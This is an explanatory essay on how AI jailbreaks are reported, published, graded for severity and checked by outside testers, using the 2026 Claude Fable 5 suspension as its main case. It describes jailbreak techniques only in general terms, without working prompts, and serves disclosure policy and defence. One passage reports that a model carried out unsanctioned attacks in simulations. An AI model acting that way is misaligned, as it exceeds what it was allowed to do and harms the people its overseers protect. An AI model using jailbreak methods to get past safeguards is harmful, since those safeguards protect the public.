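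Someone who finds a flaw first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the tool directs her to the proper authorities and doesn't accept the material. Otherwise she fills in at least six fields and can add many more. The tool produces a report that other organisations' software can read, suggests recipients and lets her choose among them.

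Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that telling a dozen organisations separately could take a day or more. Their tool could save a finder much of that work, but they acknowledge that at launch it was still a demonstration and could deliver reports to only a few organisations. One of its routes leads to CERT/CC, where specialists review a report and, if it seems serious enough, arrange disclosure with the affected companies.

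Sending a report to more recipients also makes a leak more likely. If each of 12 recipients had a 1% chance of leaking a jailbreak before the fix, the chance of at least one leak would be about 11%. FLARE-AI keeps no central store of reports by default, so a thief can't steal them all at once, but the recipients still have copies. Someone who finds a dangerous biology jailbreak might therefore report it only to the developers whose models it affects.

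### Publishing a technique

Many people who find a jailbreak skip all of these channels and post it on social media, and there are reasonable arguments for doing so. Every developer gets the warning at once, including those that don't accept reports, and a company that ignored a private email may respond quickly to bad publicity. Other researchers can check the claim and build on it. Without shared evidence, a dispute about a jailbreak may depend on whom people trust, as Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* observed in June.

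The argument against posting jailbreaks on social media is that criminals can see them too. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking to get help with weapons and attack plans. Such people may lack the skill to discover a good technique but still be able to copy one.

Whether publishing a jailbreak reduces misuse can depend on how quickly the developer would fix it after a private report. Suppose that two criminals have already found the microbiologist's technique, that 200 more would use it if she posted it, and that publicity would get it fixed in three days. Publication would then allow 202 × 3 = 606 days of misuse, counting each criminal's days separately. If she reports it privately, only the original two can use it, so publication leads to less misuse only if the developer would take more than 303 days to fix it after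 a private report. Barton-Cooper had been waiting about that long for a proper reply from xAI when his essay appeared.

Now suppose she sets a 90-day embargo. A developer that fixes the flaw on the last day allows 180 days of misuse. One that waits for publication and then takes three days to fix it allows 786 days, more than if she had published immediately. With these invented numbers, the embargo is still better on average unless more than about 70% of developers would ignore it. Publication looks worse if the technique also works on models whose developers are slow to respond, and far worse if it works on open-weight models.

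Researchers can also publish what they found without publishing how to repeat it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave do this themselves. They tell readers that the jailbreak of xAI's model was universal and what it produced, but not how it worked. The UK's AI Security Institute likewise held back some details of its automated attack. The choice isn't limited to everything or nothing:

| What the researcher publishes | Who can use it |
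|---|---|
| That a jailbreak exists, and its effects | Customers and officials can press for a fix; attackers learn that there is something to find |
| The general kind of technique | Other developers can test for it; skilled attackers can try to rebuild it |
| The full method | Researchers can repeat the work, and so can patient attackers |
| Working prompts | Anyone, immediately |

In 2024 Longpre and colleagues found no settled norm about which of these to release or whether to warn the company first. Out of caution, some researchers told only close personal contacts, so others who needed the findings never got them.

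Withholding the prompts works best when the attack would still be hard to reproduce, as with the UK institute's attack, which took an expert weeks to reproduce. With a simple jailbreak, a general description may be all a criminal needs. If the bookshop's filter fails whenever a customer writes in Breton, a researcher who announces that it fails in a minor Celtic language has revealed the jailbreak, even if she prints no example. Until the developer has fixed it, she should publish only that the jailbreak exists and what its effects are.

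## How should the severity of a jailbreak be judged?

How long a finder waits before publishing a jailbreak, and how fast the developer acts on it, should depend on how dangerous it is. In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how dangerous one jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 was, and the dispute kept the model offline for nearly three weeks.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

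Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. According to CNAS, US officials heard within days that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken it and could apparently extract information useful for cyberattacks. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using the model. It used export controls, which the government had never before used to restrict an AI model. The order took effect immediately and also covered Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone.

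On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

While the model was offline, the public heard two incompatible descriptions of the jailbreak. The administration attributed the report to a "highly credible trusted partner", which describes the source but gives outsiders no way to judge the jailbreak. According to CNAS, the Commerce Department acted after Anthropic didn't immediately fix the problem and disable access. Anthropic described the problem as "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and complained that it had received only "verbal evidence". Two days before the order, the company had apologised for hiding another safeguard in the same model, which probably made its assurances harder to accept.

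Anthropic gave a fuller account on 30 June, after reviewing the report with the government and Amazon. The Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic describes this as routine defensive work that its classifiers block only as a precaution. In response, it trained a classifier that blocks the technique almost every time but also interferes with some harmless coding requests. Anthropic says the few answers that still get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker.

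CNAS, writing while Fable 5 was still offline, didn't take either side, and could say only that the severity of the jailbreak remained contested.

CNAS also mentions a second jailbreak that received much less attention. It says Anthropic reported in its model card for Fable 5 that the UK's AI Security Institute had developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours, then extended it within days to long tasks in which the model works as an agent. Yet on 30 June Anthropic wrote that the jailbreaks reported so far were all minor and that nobody had discovered a universal one. Both statements could be true if the institute's jailbreak was narrow, or if Anthropic fixed it before release and was counting only later ones. Readers could have known which explanation was correct if a severity grade for that jailbreak had been published.

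### The test with weaker models

Anthropic's main evidence was a comparison with other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all find the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report. Every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of how to exploit the one flaw. The jailbreak gave criminals no uplift if they could get all of this elsewhere.

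The comparison is relevant, but it covers only the outputs in the report. Suppose a customer tricks a bookshop's chatbot into naming the murderer in a novel whose ending is on Wikipedia. She gains nothing, but the same trick might work on a novel published that morning, and the shop would have to test it to find out. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no cyber abilities unique to Mythos-level models, but its account includes no results from trying it on harder flaws.

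Saying that a weaker model "could" find a flaw also leaves out how often it does. Suppose 1,000 programs contain one flaw each, and a weaker model finds a given flaw in 1 of 20 tries, while a jailbroken Fable 5 finds it in 19 of 20. Both models could find any of the flaws, but in one pass through the programs, the weaker model would find about 50 and Fable 5 about 950. An attacker could find about 640 by making 20 passes with the weaker model, but would have to pay for the extra requests and sort the real flaws from the false reports. Anthropic published no success rates, though it could have done so without revealing how the jailbreak worked.

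### Three proposed scales

Security teams score ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10 using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that jailbreaks need something similar. If a class of security problem will never be fully solved, organisations need a standard way to describe severity to decide what to deal with first.

Three proposals for judging severity appeared within five months. CNAS published four axes on 26 June. Anthropic outlined four criteria on 30 June. In July it followed with a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Amazon is therefore helping to write the rules for judging reports like its own. In November the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework, which is open for public comment until 21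 December 2026.

| | Anthropic's draft | CNAS | Frontier Model Forum 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can an attacker newly do? | Capability gain | Unlocks | Capability gain |
| How much does the jailbreak open up? | Breadth | Universality | Capability scope |
| Does it work on long tasks? | No separate axis | Depth | No separate axis |
| How much work is an attack? | Ease of weaponization | No separate axis | Ease of deployment |
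| How easily can others get it? | Discoverability | Diffusion | Ease of discovery |
| Result | A level from CJS-0 to CJS-4 | A judgement on each axis | A rating that combines the four factors |

Anthropic is a member of the Forum, and the Forum's four factors are so similar to Anthropic's that they are probably based on the July draft.

Only CNAS has an axis for depth, which distinguishes a jailbreak that works for one question from one that lasts through a conversation or a long agentic task. The UK institute's jailbreak of Fable 5 became more severe on that axis when the institute extended it to agentic work. Under Anthropic's draft, the change would count only indirectly, for instance if the longer tasks gave attackers a greater capability gain.

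Anthropic's draft considers hacking expertise under capability gain and expertise in using language models under ease of weaponization. The highest score for capability gain, 4, is for output at the level of a domain expert or help that greatly speeds up such experts, with severe consequences if misused. A jailbreak that helps expert hackers with very hard problems but needs a lot of skilled prompting each time would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization. The quality of the output also affects the capability gain. If a jailbroken model reports 50 flaws and only two are real, the attacker has to use his own judgement to identify them, when he wanted the model to do that.

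Graders add up the four scores, with one exception:

initial score = 0 if *G* = 0, and otherwise *G* + *B* + *W* + *D*

where *G* is capability gain, *B* is breadth, *W* is ease of weaponization and *D* is discoverability. The total determines a level: informational (CJS-0), low, medium, high or critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below.

Adding the scores makes sense if each extra point multiplies the danger. The risk from a jailbreak is roughly the harm from one attack, times the number of different attacks it allows, times the number of people able to carry them out. Taking logarithms turns that product into a sum. If the harm is zero, the risk is zero however many people have the technique. But zero has no logarithm, so a scale that adds scores needs a separate rule for that case. Anthropic doesn't derive its scale this way, although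 it calls the levels "logarithmic in spirit".

The wide spacing of the levels helps to explain why officials might act before they know the facts. Suppose that each level is five times as serious as the one below, and that an official who has heard only a summary thinks a jailbreak is 80% likely to be low and 20% likely to be high. Counting a low jailbreak as 1, its expected seriousness is

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 25 = 5.8

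which is slightly more than a medium one (5). This supports a quick response, though not necessarily an order that takes the model away from everyone. CNAS lists milder measures too, such as patching the jailbreak, correcting the safeguards more broadly or limiting access to users whose identity the developer has verified.

Adding up scores can also understate the severity of a jailbreak that is very bad in one respect but mild in others. For example, a jailbreak that produces a single devastating flaw in widely used software might score low for breadth and discoverability. Anthropic therefore lets graders raise the calculated level, but never lower it. They can raise it when one output is severe enough by itself, when nobody can fix the weakness soon, or when the jailbreak becomes worse in combination with others.

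According to Ferreira's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (2026), the Forum's framework instead grades each factor from 0 to 3, groups the factors under severity and likelihood, and uses capability gain to set both a floor and a ceiling. The ceiling can stop a trivial jailbreak from ranking high just because it is widely available, and the floor can stop a very dangerous one from ranking low because it is hard to find.

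### Log4Shell at two dates

Anthropic scores its Log4Shell example at two dates. On both, someone jailbreaks a model and gets it to find the flaw.

| | December 2021 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Can other tools find the flaw? | No | Yes, every scanner detects it |
| Capability gain | Above zero | Zero |
| The other three axes | Count towards the total | Don't count |
| Result | More severe | CJS-0 |

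Suppose that in 2021 the jailbreak gets 4 for capability gain and 2 for ease of weaponization. It gets 0 for breadth, because the technique works on only a single vulnerability, and 0 for discoverability, because only a trusted reporter knows it. The total is 6. Today the capability gain is 0, so the grader stops there and the total is 0, even if the jailbreak is just as easy to use as before and thousands of people know it.

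Anthropic's scale rates only what a jailbreak adds to an attacker's other means of finding a flaw, so the rating can change over time as those alternatives change, even if the model does the same thing. CVSS rates the flaw itself. Log4Shell still has the maximum score of 10 because an unpatched server is as exposed to it now as in 2021.

By the same rule, the Amazon technique would be CJS-0 if Anthropic is right that weaker models offered the same help. But if officials thought Fable 5 found the flaws a little more reliably and gave the technique 1 for capability gain, the other axes would count too. With 2 for breadth and 2 for ease of weaponization, the total would rise from 0 to 5. The scale wouldn't have ended the dispute in June, but it would have narrowed it to how well other available tools do the same work, which both sides could test.

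An agreed severity grade might also have spared some programmers needless interruptions. If the Amazon technique really was CJS-0, Anthropic trained a classifier that interrupts harmless coding to stop a jailbreak that gave attackers nothing. Anthropic had little choice while the model was offline, because there was no accepted standard it could use to argue for leaving the technique alone.

### Publishing a technique raises its score

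All three proposals judge severity partly by how easily other people can obtain the jailbreak. In Anthropic's draft, a public technique gets the maximum score for discoverability, while one that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, gets zero. CNAS uses a finer scale, which runs from a technique that only one sophisticated team can reproduce, to one known to groups that share methods, to an openly published technique, and finally to an openly published prompt. Publishing a jailbreak that offers real uplift therefore makes it more severe, even though the model's behavior has not changed.

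Scoring a jailbreak as more severe when more people know it is reasonable as a measure of danger, since 200 criminals can do more harm with a technique than two can. But if the developer also uses the score to decide how quickly to act, it can reward researchers for publishing. Suppose a developer promises to fix high-severity jailbreaks within three days and medium ones within 30. A researcher reports a jailbreak confidentially, and it is scored as medium because nobody else knows it. If she posts it online, the score rises to high, and she would get the fix up to 27 days sooner.

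A developer can remove this incentive by scoring each jailbreak twice, once under current conditions and once as if the technique were already public, and using the higher score to set its deadline. CVSS already has a base score that describes the flaw and a separate, optional adjustment that reflects whether attackers have a working exploit.

Anthropic's draft is also unclear about how to score a simple jailbreak that only one person has reported. It gives full marks to a technique "so easy to find that it might as well be public", but zero to one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential. If the bookshop's filter fails whenever a customer writes in Breton, and the only customer to report this has told nobody else, the shop could justify either score. Full marks would be safer, because other customers will think to try Breton.

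Outside testers could provide better evidence of how soon others will find a technique than the reporter's silence does. A grader could use cost estimates like those in FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, but these depend heavily on who is searching. FAR.AI's random search found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5, whereas the UK institute's specialists found some kind of jailbreak within hours.

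Counting publication as part of severity also makes a rating harder to challenge. A researcher who thinks a developer has underrated her jailbreak may need to publish enough for others to repeat it. Doing so raises the rating, and she may get the blame for the added danger. CNAS proposes that a government process authorise public disclosure in a way that minimises the security risk, but the finder could then no longer be free to publish once an embargo ends.

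When the capability gain is zero, however, publication leaves the score at zero. If Anthropic was right about the Amazon technique, publishing it would not have raised its severity on the company's own scale, and outsiders could have checked the company's account. There is still a case for caution, because an attacker might develop a harmless technique into a harmful one. Graders would have to use their discretion to raise the level for that risk.

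### Who assigns the grade?

A developer is the obvious first grader, since it knows its own safeguards and receives the reports. Anthropic set up its HackerOne programme for this purpose. But a developer has an interest in giving jailbreaks of its own product low scores. The rule against lowering a calculated level doesn't remove this conflict of interest, because the developer also calculates the level and can end the scoring immediately by finding no capability gain. In June, Anthropic itself ran the comparison with weaker models. The public learned of the favourable opinion of CAISI, the government's testing centre, from Anthropic's announcement.

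CNAS would give the work to CAISI and the National Security Agency. They would reproduce each reported attack, try variants of it and test it on models from across the industry. Trying variants would show whether a technique that finds easy flaws can also find hard ones, which Anthropic's comparison left open. But the government isn't always a neutral judge either. After it took a widely used model offline, its officials had their own reason to find the jailbreak serious.

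The independent clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would have less at stake in such a dispute, though it would still depend on developers for money and cooperation.

To help the government judge future cases, Anthropic has promised designated agencies early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and help from its technical staff in testing them. It has also promised to notify the agencies of significant jailbreaks and share the new safeguards it builds in response. With this access, officials could check a developer's severity grade before deciding whether to restrict a model, but the public would still have to trust either the developer or the government.

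Nobody has yet shown that different graders would give the same jailbreak the same grade. If each level represents five times the danger of the one below, two graders who differ by two levels disagree about the danger by a factor of 25. The Forum could easily check whether graders agree by giving the same 20 jailbreak reports to a developer, a government team and an independent group, and comparing their grades. Kumari reports that the Forum plans to test version 1.0 against a range of jailbreaks, which would be a good opportunity for this comparison.

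### A baseline that moves

Graders measure capability gain against the tools that attackers already have, so a grade can become wrong even if the jailbreak doesn't change. Ferreira reports that the Forum's framework also uses a moving baseline. A fixed baseline would be worse, because developers would have to treat help with Log4Shell as an emergency forever. But with a moving baseline, every grade needs a date, and someone has to rescore the jailbreak when better tools appear.

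Anthropic counts weaker AI models among the existing tools, which raises the question of whether a jailbroken model counts. Suppose it does, and that attackers can jailbreak two companies' equally capable models. Each jailbreak scores zero, because it gives an attacker nothing he couldn't get by jailbreaking the other model. Neither company has a reason to act, although attackers would lose the capability if both did. The situation in June was similar. Anthropic's comparison included GPT-5.5, which the UK institute had jailbroken in six hours in April, and Anthropic doesn't say whether the other models needed a jailbreak to find the flaws.

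A grader could avoid circular reasoning by counting only what a closed model will do for an ordinary user. The grader would have to count everything an open-weight model can do, because no company can withdraw such a model.

Judging each jailbreak against the tools attackers already have can also hide a slow increase in danger. Suppose that every six months a jailbreak of the newest model lets attackers do 30% more harm than they could with existing tools, and a gain of this size scores low. If that level of help becomes widely available before the next jailbreak, attackers can do nearly five times as much harm after three years (1.3⁶ ≈ 4.8), though no jailbreak has scored above low. Governments would need to track the total increase as well as the individual scores. They could do so at the monthly meetings CNAS proposes, where officials and developers would monitor whether attackers or defenders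 are ahead.

### Jailbreaks outside cybersecurity

Anthropic's draft and the Forum's framework cover only cyber jailbreaks. CNAS's axes could apply to any subject, but CNAS describes them in a few sentences and gives no scoring rules. None of the three therefore provides a detailed scale for judging a jailbreak that gets a model to help with a biological weapon.

The same questions would make sense for biology, but capability gain would be much harder to measure. A security researcher can run an exploit on a test machine to see whether it works, but nobody can responsibly test a recipe for a pathogen. Graders would have to rely on experts to judge whether the instructions are correct and how far they go beyond published papers.

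One existing score does cover other subjects. 0DIN, a bug bounty for AI that Mozilla launched, has a Jailbreak Evaluation Framework whose scoring extends to illicit drugs, chemical and biological threats, genetic manipulation and copyright violations, according to Thal (2026), in *JEF Framework Expansion*. Each module measures how much prohibited content a model produces, from 0 to 100. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* then calculates the overall score as

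10 × (0.25*V* + 0.15*M* + 0.3*R* + 0.3*F*)

where *V* is the share of companies affected, *M* the share of models, *R* the share of subjects on which the technique works and *F* the average fidelity of the output. In its worked example, a technique affects three of five companies and seven of ten models, works on two of three subjects and reaches 80% fidelity. It scores 6.95.

A technique that works on only one model from one company, but on every subject and with perfect fidelity, scores 6.65. That is slightly less than 0DIN's example, even if that model is far more capable than all the others. The formula has no terms for uplift or discoverability, so the score wouldn't fall when other tools caught up or rise when the technique was published. That makes it steadier than the three newer scales and more useful for comparing techniques, but it is a poor guide to whether a government should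 step in.

None of these scores fully reflects what the jailbroken model can access. Kumari reports that Microsoft advises judging an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access or automated actions, rather than by the technique alone. The developer can grade the technique, but only the business that deployed the model knows which records and tools the model can reach.

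## Can outsiders check a safeguard whose details stay secret?

A developer can publish a summary of a safeguard's design, give regulators the full document and let a few chosen testers attack the running system. The public then has to rely on the regulators and testers for whatever the summary leaves out.

### What each group needs

Suppose a developer announces that its new model resists jailbreaks. Different people would need different information to judge that claim:

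| Who | What they would need | What they could then judge |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Which harms and attackers the claim covers, what counted as a jailbreak, who tested which version, for how long, and what they found | Whether the claim means much |
| Regulators | The full safeguard plan, known weaknesses, records of incidents and the reason for every redaction | Whether the public summary is fair, and whether the developer does what it promised |
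| Testers | The running system, the design of its safeguards, accounts that survive repeated attacks, and a version with the filters off | Whether the safeguards work |

The public can learn a good deal about a secret safeguard from a few numbers. If testers spent 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, the true rate could still be as high as about three per 1,000 hours, by the rule of three. If 200 criminals of similar skill then spent ten hours each, they might find as many as six. Readers also need to know how skilled the testers were, because 1,000 hours of work by amateurs is poor evidence of what experts could find. Publishing this information wouldn't help an attacker much, since it doesn't indicate where to look.

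### How the British and American institutes test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests safeguards by agreement with their developers. Its *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* (2025) describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. AISI sees details of their safeguards and, as a trusted tester, can switch off a developer's cyber filters to find out what the underlying model can do. A tester can then compare results with the filters on and off to see how much protection the filters provide.

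According to techUK (2024), a trade association for British technology companies, the institute also keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can manipulate the tests. It publishes selected results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive and national security information, and doesn't intend them as a certification of safety. The reason for hiding the methods is fair, because if the bookshop knew which 50 questions an inspector would ask its chatbot, it could train the filter on those 50.

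The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has a weaker legal basis. As of June 2026, Congress had not formally authorised it, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The draft bill would authorise both the center and funding of $100 million a year for three years. An executive order of 2 June directed agencies to devise a framework through which developers could give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. But under the order, this framework doesn't authorise compulsory licensing or advance approval, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

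These arrangements leave the developer with a lot of control, because it decides how much access to give and could offer less after results it disliked. The public also often learns the results from the company itself, as it did with the jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol and with CAISI's good opinion of Claude Fable 5's safeguards. Still, AISI does publish unwelcome findings about companies that cooperate with it. On 28 September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models did.

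### The UK institute's five steps

Even with full access, a tester needs a definite claim to test. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025) asks developers to work through five steps:

1. State what the safeguards have to achieve, preferably with the attackers and assumptions in mind. A usage policy may forbid users to carry out cyberattacks. The matching requirement is that the safeguards must prevent them from doing so, which a tester can show to be false.
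2. List the safeguards. Some stop the system from giving harmful help, some keep dangerous people from using it at all, and some keep the others effective as attacks change.
3. Collect evidence that they work, for example from red-teaming, and have outsiders either gather this evidence or assess it.
4. Plan regular retests, because new jailbreaks appear after release.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are good enough, and justify the decision.

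AISI would like developers to show this justification to relevant outsiders for criticism, and perhaps to publish a redacted version. It accepts that not all parties need every detail about the safeguards, but the reason it gives is that some details are commercially sensitive, rather than that they could help attackers.

### A safety case for misuse

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers in other industries write them, and a developer can use one to set out the justification in the fifth step. Clymer and colleagues, some of whom work at AISI, wrote an example for an imaginary developer whose model could, without safeguards, help a novice cause large-scale harm.

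The developer wants to show that the guarded model doesn't raise the risk of such harm above a stated limit. The argument depends on three claims:

- The model could raise the risk that far only by helping novices along one particular route.
- While the safeguards and procedures stay in place, the risk along that route stays below the limit.
- The safeguards will stay in place, or improve, for as long as the model is available.

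Each claim rests on smaller ones. To support the second, for example, the developer has to show that its red team was at least as dangerous as the novices. Clymer and colleagues would hire people with a record of evading safeguards, pay them large sums for succeeding, and make sure they own no shares in the company. The developer may patch the jailbreaks they find but may not otherwise train its safeguards on their attempts, because the filters might learn to stop only these people. A separate team tries to get around the identity checks, and experts estimate how much easier that would be for someone willing to break the law.

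The developer then turns the results into an estimate of risk:

risk = *a* × *D* × average of *p*(*t*)

Here *a* is the number of people who try each year, *D* is the damage from one success, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after working for a time *t*, averaged over how long different people keep trying. The model's contribution is the risk with the guarded model minus the risk with no model.

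Suppose ten people try each year, and half give up after a month and half after six months. Without the model, those who give up after a month never succeed, and the others succeed 0.2% of the time. With the guarded model, these rates are 0.1% and 1%. The average rises from 0.1% to 0.55%, which means 0.045 additional successes a year, or one every 22 years. With the same safeguards, there would be one every five or six years if 40 people tried instead of ten, and no red team can measure how many people will try.

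Experts have to supply that number, and their judgement appears as evidence in seven places in the example, including for the claim that only one route to harm matters. An outsider who disagrees with the experts can at least see which claim the disagreement affects, which is hard to do when a company simply announces that its safeguards are strong. Clymer and colleagues admit that their method is poorly suited to some dangers, especially those where an attacker needs only a few answers. A case built entirely on cautious assumptions may also "cry wolf" and burden the company unnecessarily.

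A safety case could also make secrecy less worrying. The red team in the example gets at least as much information about the safeguards as a novice could have. If the team had the full design and the risk stayed below the limit, the safeguards would satisfy Kerckhoffs's principle. The developer could then publish the claims, the red team's working hours and the final estimate, while withholding the harmful test requests and the jailbreaks that worked. Readers would have to trust someone's account of what the team knew, but the safety claim wouldn't depend on the design staying secret.

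### What the law makes developers show

Developers share most of this by choice, but some governments now set a minimum. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies that provide the most advanced models. The safety and security chapter of the accompanying Code of Practice describes one way to comply with those duties, according to the drafters' introduction on artificialintelligenceact.eu. New York's legislature passed the first version of its RAISE Act in June 2025, and California passed its own law, SB 53, that September.

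| | What must be public | What the developer may remove | Who gets the full text |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Summaries of the developer's safety framework and its report on each model, where these help to assess or reduce the risk | Details that would weaken the safeguards; sensitive commercial information | The EU's AI Office, with narrow exceptions for national security law |
| California's SB 53 | The framework, and a report with each new frontier model | What it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey other laws | No agency routinely; the developer keeps it for five years |
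| New York's RAISE Act, as first passed | The safety and security protocol | Trade secrets, private or legally protected information, and details that could endanger the public | The attorney general and the state's homeland security division, on request |

In Europe, the AI Office reads the developer's unredacted text, but the public gets a summary that doesn't have to mark what it omits. California requires the developer to describe what it redacted and why, as far as it safely can, but officials don't routinely see the redacted text. The two rules would work well together, because the public would know where text had been removed and a regulator would have read it.

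The first version of New York's act gave officials access to nearly everything on request. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to rework it to resemble California's law. The table therefore shows the stricter first version, not the rules that apply from January 2027.

All three texts let developers remove commercial secrets as well as security details, so readers can't tell why something was removed unless the developer has to give a reason, as it does in California.

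Illinois's law, SB 315, adds audits. An auditor can read what the public can't, but what she learns depends on what she is asked to assess. Suppose the bookshop promises in its framework to test its filter once a year, in English, and does so. An auditor who only checks whether the shop kept its promise will find that it did. If she also has to judge whether the promise was good enough, she may object that English tests don't cover the half of its customers who write in Welsh.

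The FRONTIER Act, a bill that two members of Congress introduced in July 2026, separates checking whether developers follow their frameworks from judging whether those frameworks are adequate. According to Amuse on X's opinion piece *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, large developers would have to publish a framework and undergo a yearly independent audit of their compliance with it. Very large ones, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over three years, would also have to hire an organisation licensed by the Commerce Department to judge the framework's adequacy.

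The bill's future is uncertain. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the original version would have replaced the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. By 1 December one of its two authors, Lori Trahan, was reworking it to override only weaker state laws, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The other, Jay Obernolte, hadn't agreed to the changes. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but President Trump could veto a bill. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Reuters, 2026) reported that in September he suggested he wouldn't sign new AI rules.

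### Evaluators inside the company

An auditor who visits once a year sees the company's decisions but not the options it rejected. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) criticises even the best current outside assessments for not making extensive use of non-public information. It recommends that auditors examine the whole organisation, including how it uses its models internally and makes decisions about safety.

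Embedded evaluators from outside organisations would go further by working inside the company while it builds a model. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower AI development. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, one of the essay's proposals, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI also agreed with Amodei that development should slow down, but this agreement doesn't commit their companies to admitting evaluators.

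A company can withdraw a pledge, or honour it by giving the evaluators little more than office space. In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, Baird (2026) therefore wants the government to require embedded independent reviewers right away. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal from November, would place teams of federal examiners at the companies that develop the most advanced models. The examiners would have full access to facilities and models, and would review the safeguards during development. They would deal only with national security, not content moderation or business decisions. Federal agencies would also publish a scale of hazard levels within six months, with required safeguards for each level.

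The proposal compares these examiners to those at large banks and nuclear power plants, and to the Pentagon staff who work inside weapons factories. It names no author or sponsor and has no bill number, so it does not appear to be before Congress. It also leaves open what the examiners could tell the public. If their reports were secret, only the government could use them to judge a safeguard.

Congressman Josh Gottheimer wants the National Security Agency to do the checking. His American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would require developers to give the agency access to covered models before release, along with information about their training, safety tests and deployment plans, according to MeriTalk. The agency would have 30 days to review a model, or 60 with an extension. A developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release, but could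 release the model without doing so if the government missed its deadline. Gottheimer argues that private testers can't replace such reviews because they lack the capacity and the security clearances.

MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* describes Senator Maria Cantwell's framework, which includes continuous testing by both government and independent experts and would require developers to give qualified testers the access they need.

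### Testers who depend on the developer

A developer that chooses its testers can end up with lenient ones even if everybody is honest. Suppose a model has a serious weakness that strict testers find 80% of the time and lenient ones 40%, and the developer starts with equal numbers of each. If it rehires only the testers who found nothing, it keeps 20% of the strict ones and 60% of the lenient ones, so three quarters of those who remain are lenient. If it does the same after a second model with a similar weakness, 90% are lenient. The statement "independent testers found no serious problem" is then much weaker evidence of safety than it was with the original testers.

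The FRONTIER Act has rules on conflicts of interest, and it would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examine the market for assessors every year. Amuse on X worries that developers will wait months for an appointment because too few organisations will qualify as assessors. A shortage of developers could do as much damage, because few companies spend $10 billion on AI in three years, and an assessor with only three such clients would be reluctant to annoy any of them. A regulator could reduce this pressure by assigning assessors to developers and paying them from a common fund.

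Government testers don't need developers' fees, but institutes that test by invitation still depend on developers for access. Legal rights of access would solve that problem. Examiners who spend years in a company's offices could still adopt its point of view, and governments may also have political reasons to find a model safe or dangerous.

### What a redaction can hide

Suppose the bookshop blacks out two sentences in its public summary, one about training its filter on questions in 20 languages and one about the filter failing in Breton. Publishing either might help a customer who wants to know the murderer's name, so the shop can honestly give that reason for removing both. But a reader who sees two black bars can't tell whether each one covers a strength of the filter or a weakness.

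A developer has a reasonable argument for hiding a weakness in its filter until it has repaired it. Hiding the weakness becomes a problem when the rest of the summary implies that there isn't one. California's law partly addresses this by forbidding developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models. A developer couldn't lawfully claim that its biological safeguards had resisted every attack if a redacted paragraph described one that succeeded. But someone would have to read the redacted paragraph to discover that the claim was false, and no agency routinely does.

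A tester or regulator who has seen the full text could publicly confirm, without revealing any details, that nothing in the redacted parts contradicts the summary. Readers would still have to trust her, but they could check her record, and she would have less to gain than the developer from a flattering summary. Redactions could also expire. Once the shop has trained its filter on Breton, it has much less reason to hide that the filter used to fail in that language.

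### New places for leaks

Every tester given full access adds another way for secrets to leak or be stolen, and a tester who works with many developers is an especially attractive target. Suppose each of five companies has a 1% chance of losing its safeguard designs in a given year, and these risks are unrelated. The chance that all five lose them in the same year is one in ten billion. If all five also give copies to one agency, and the agency has a 1% chance that year of a breach that exposes all of them, that chance rises to about one in a hundred.

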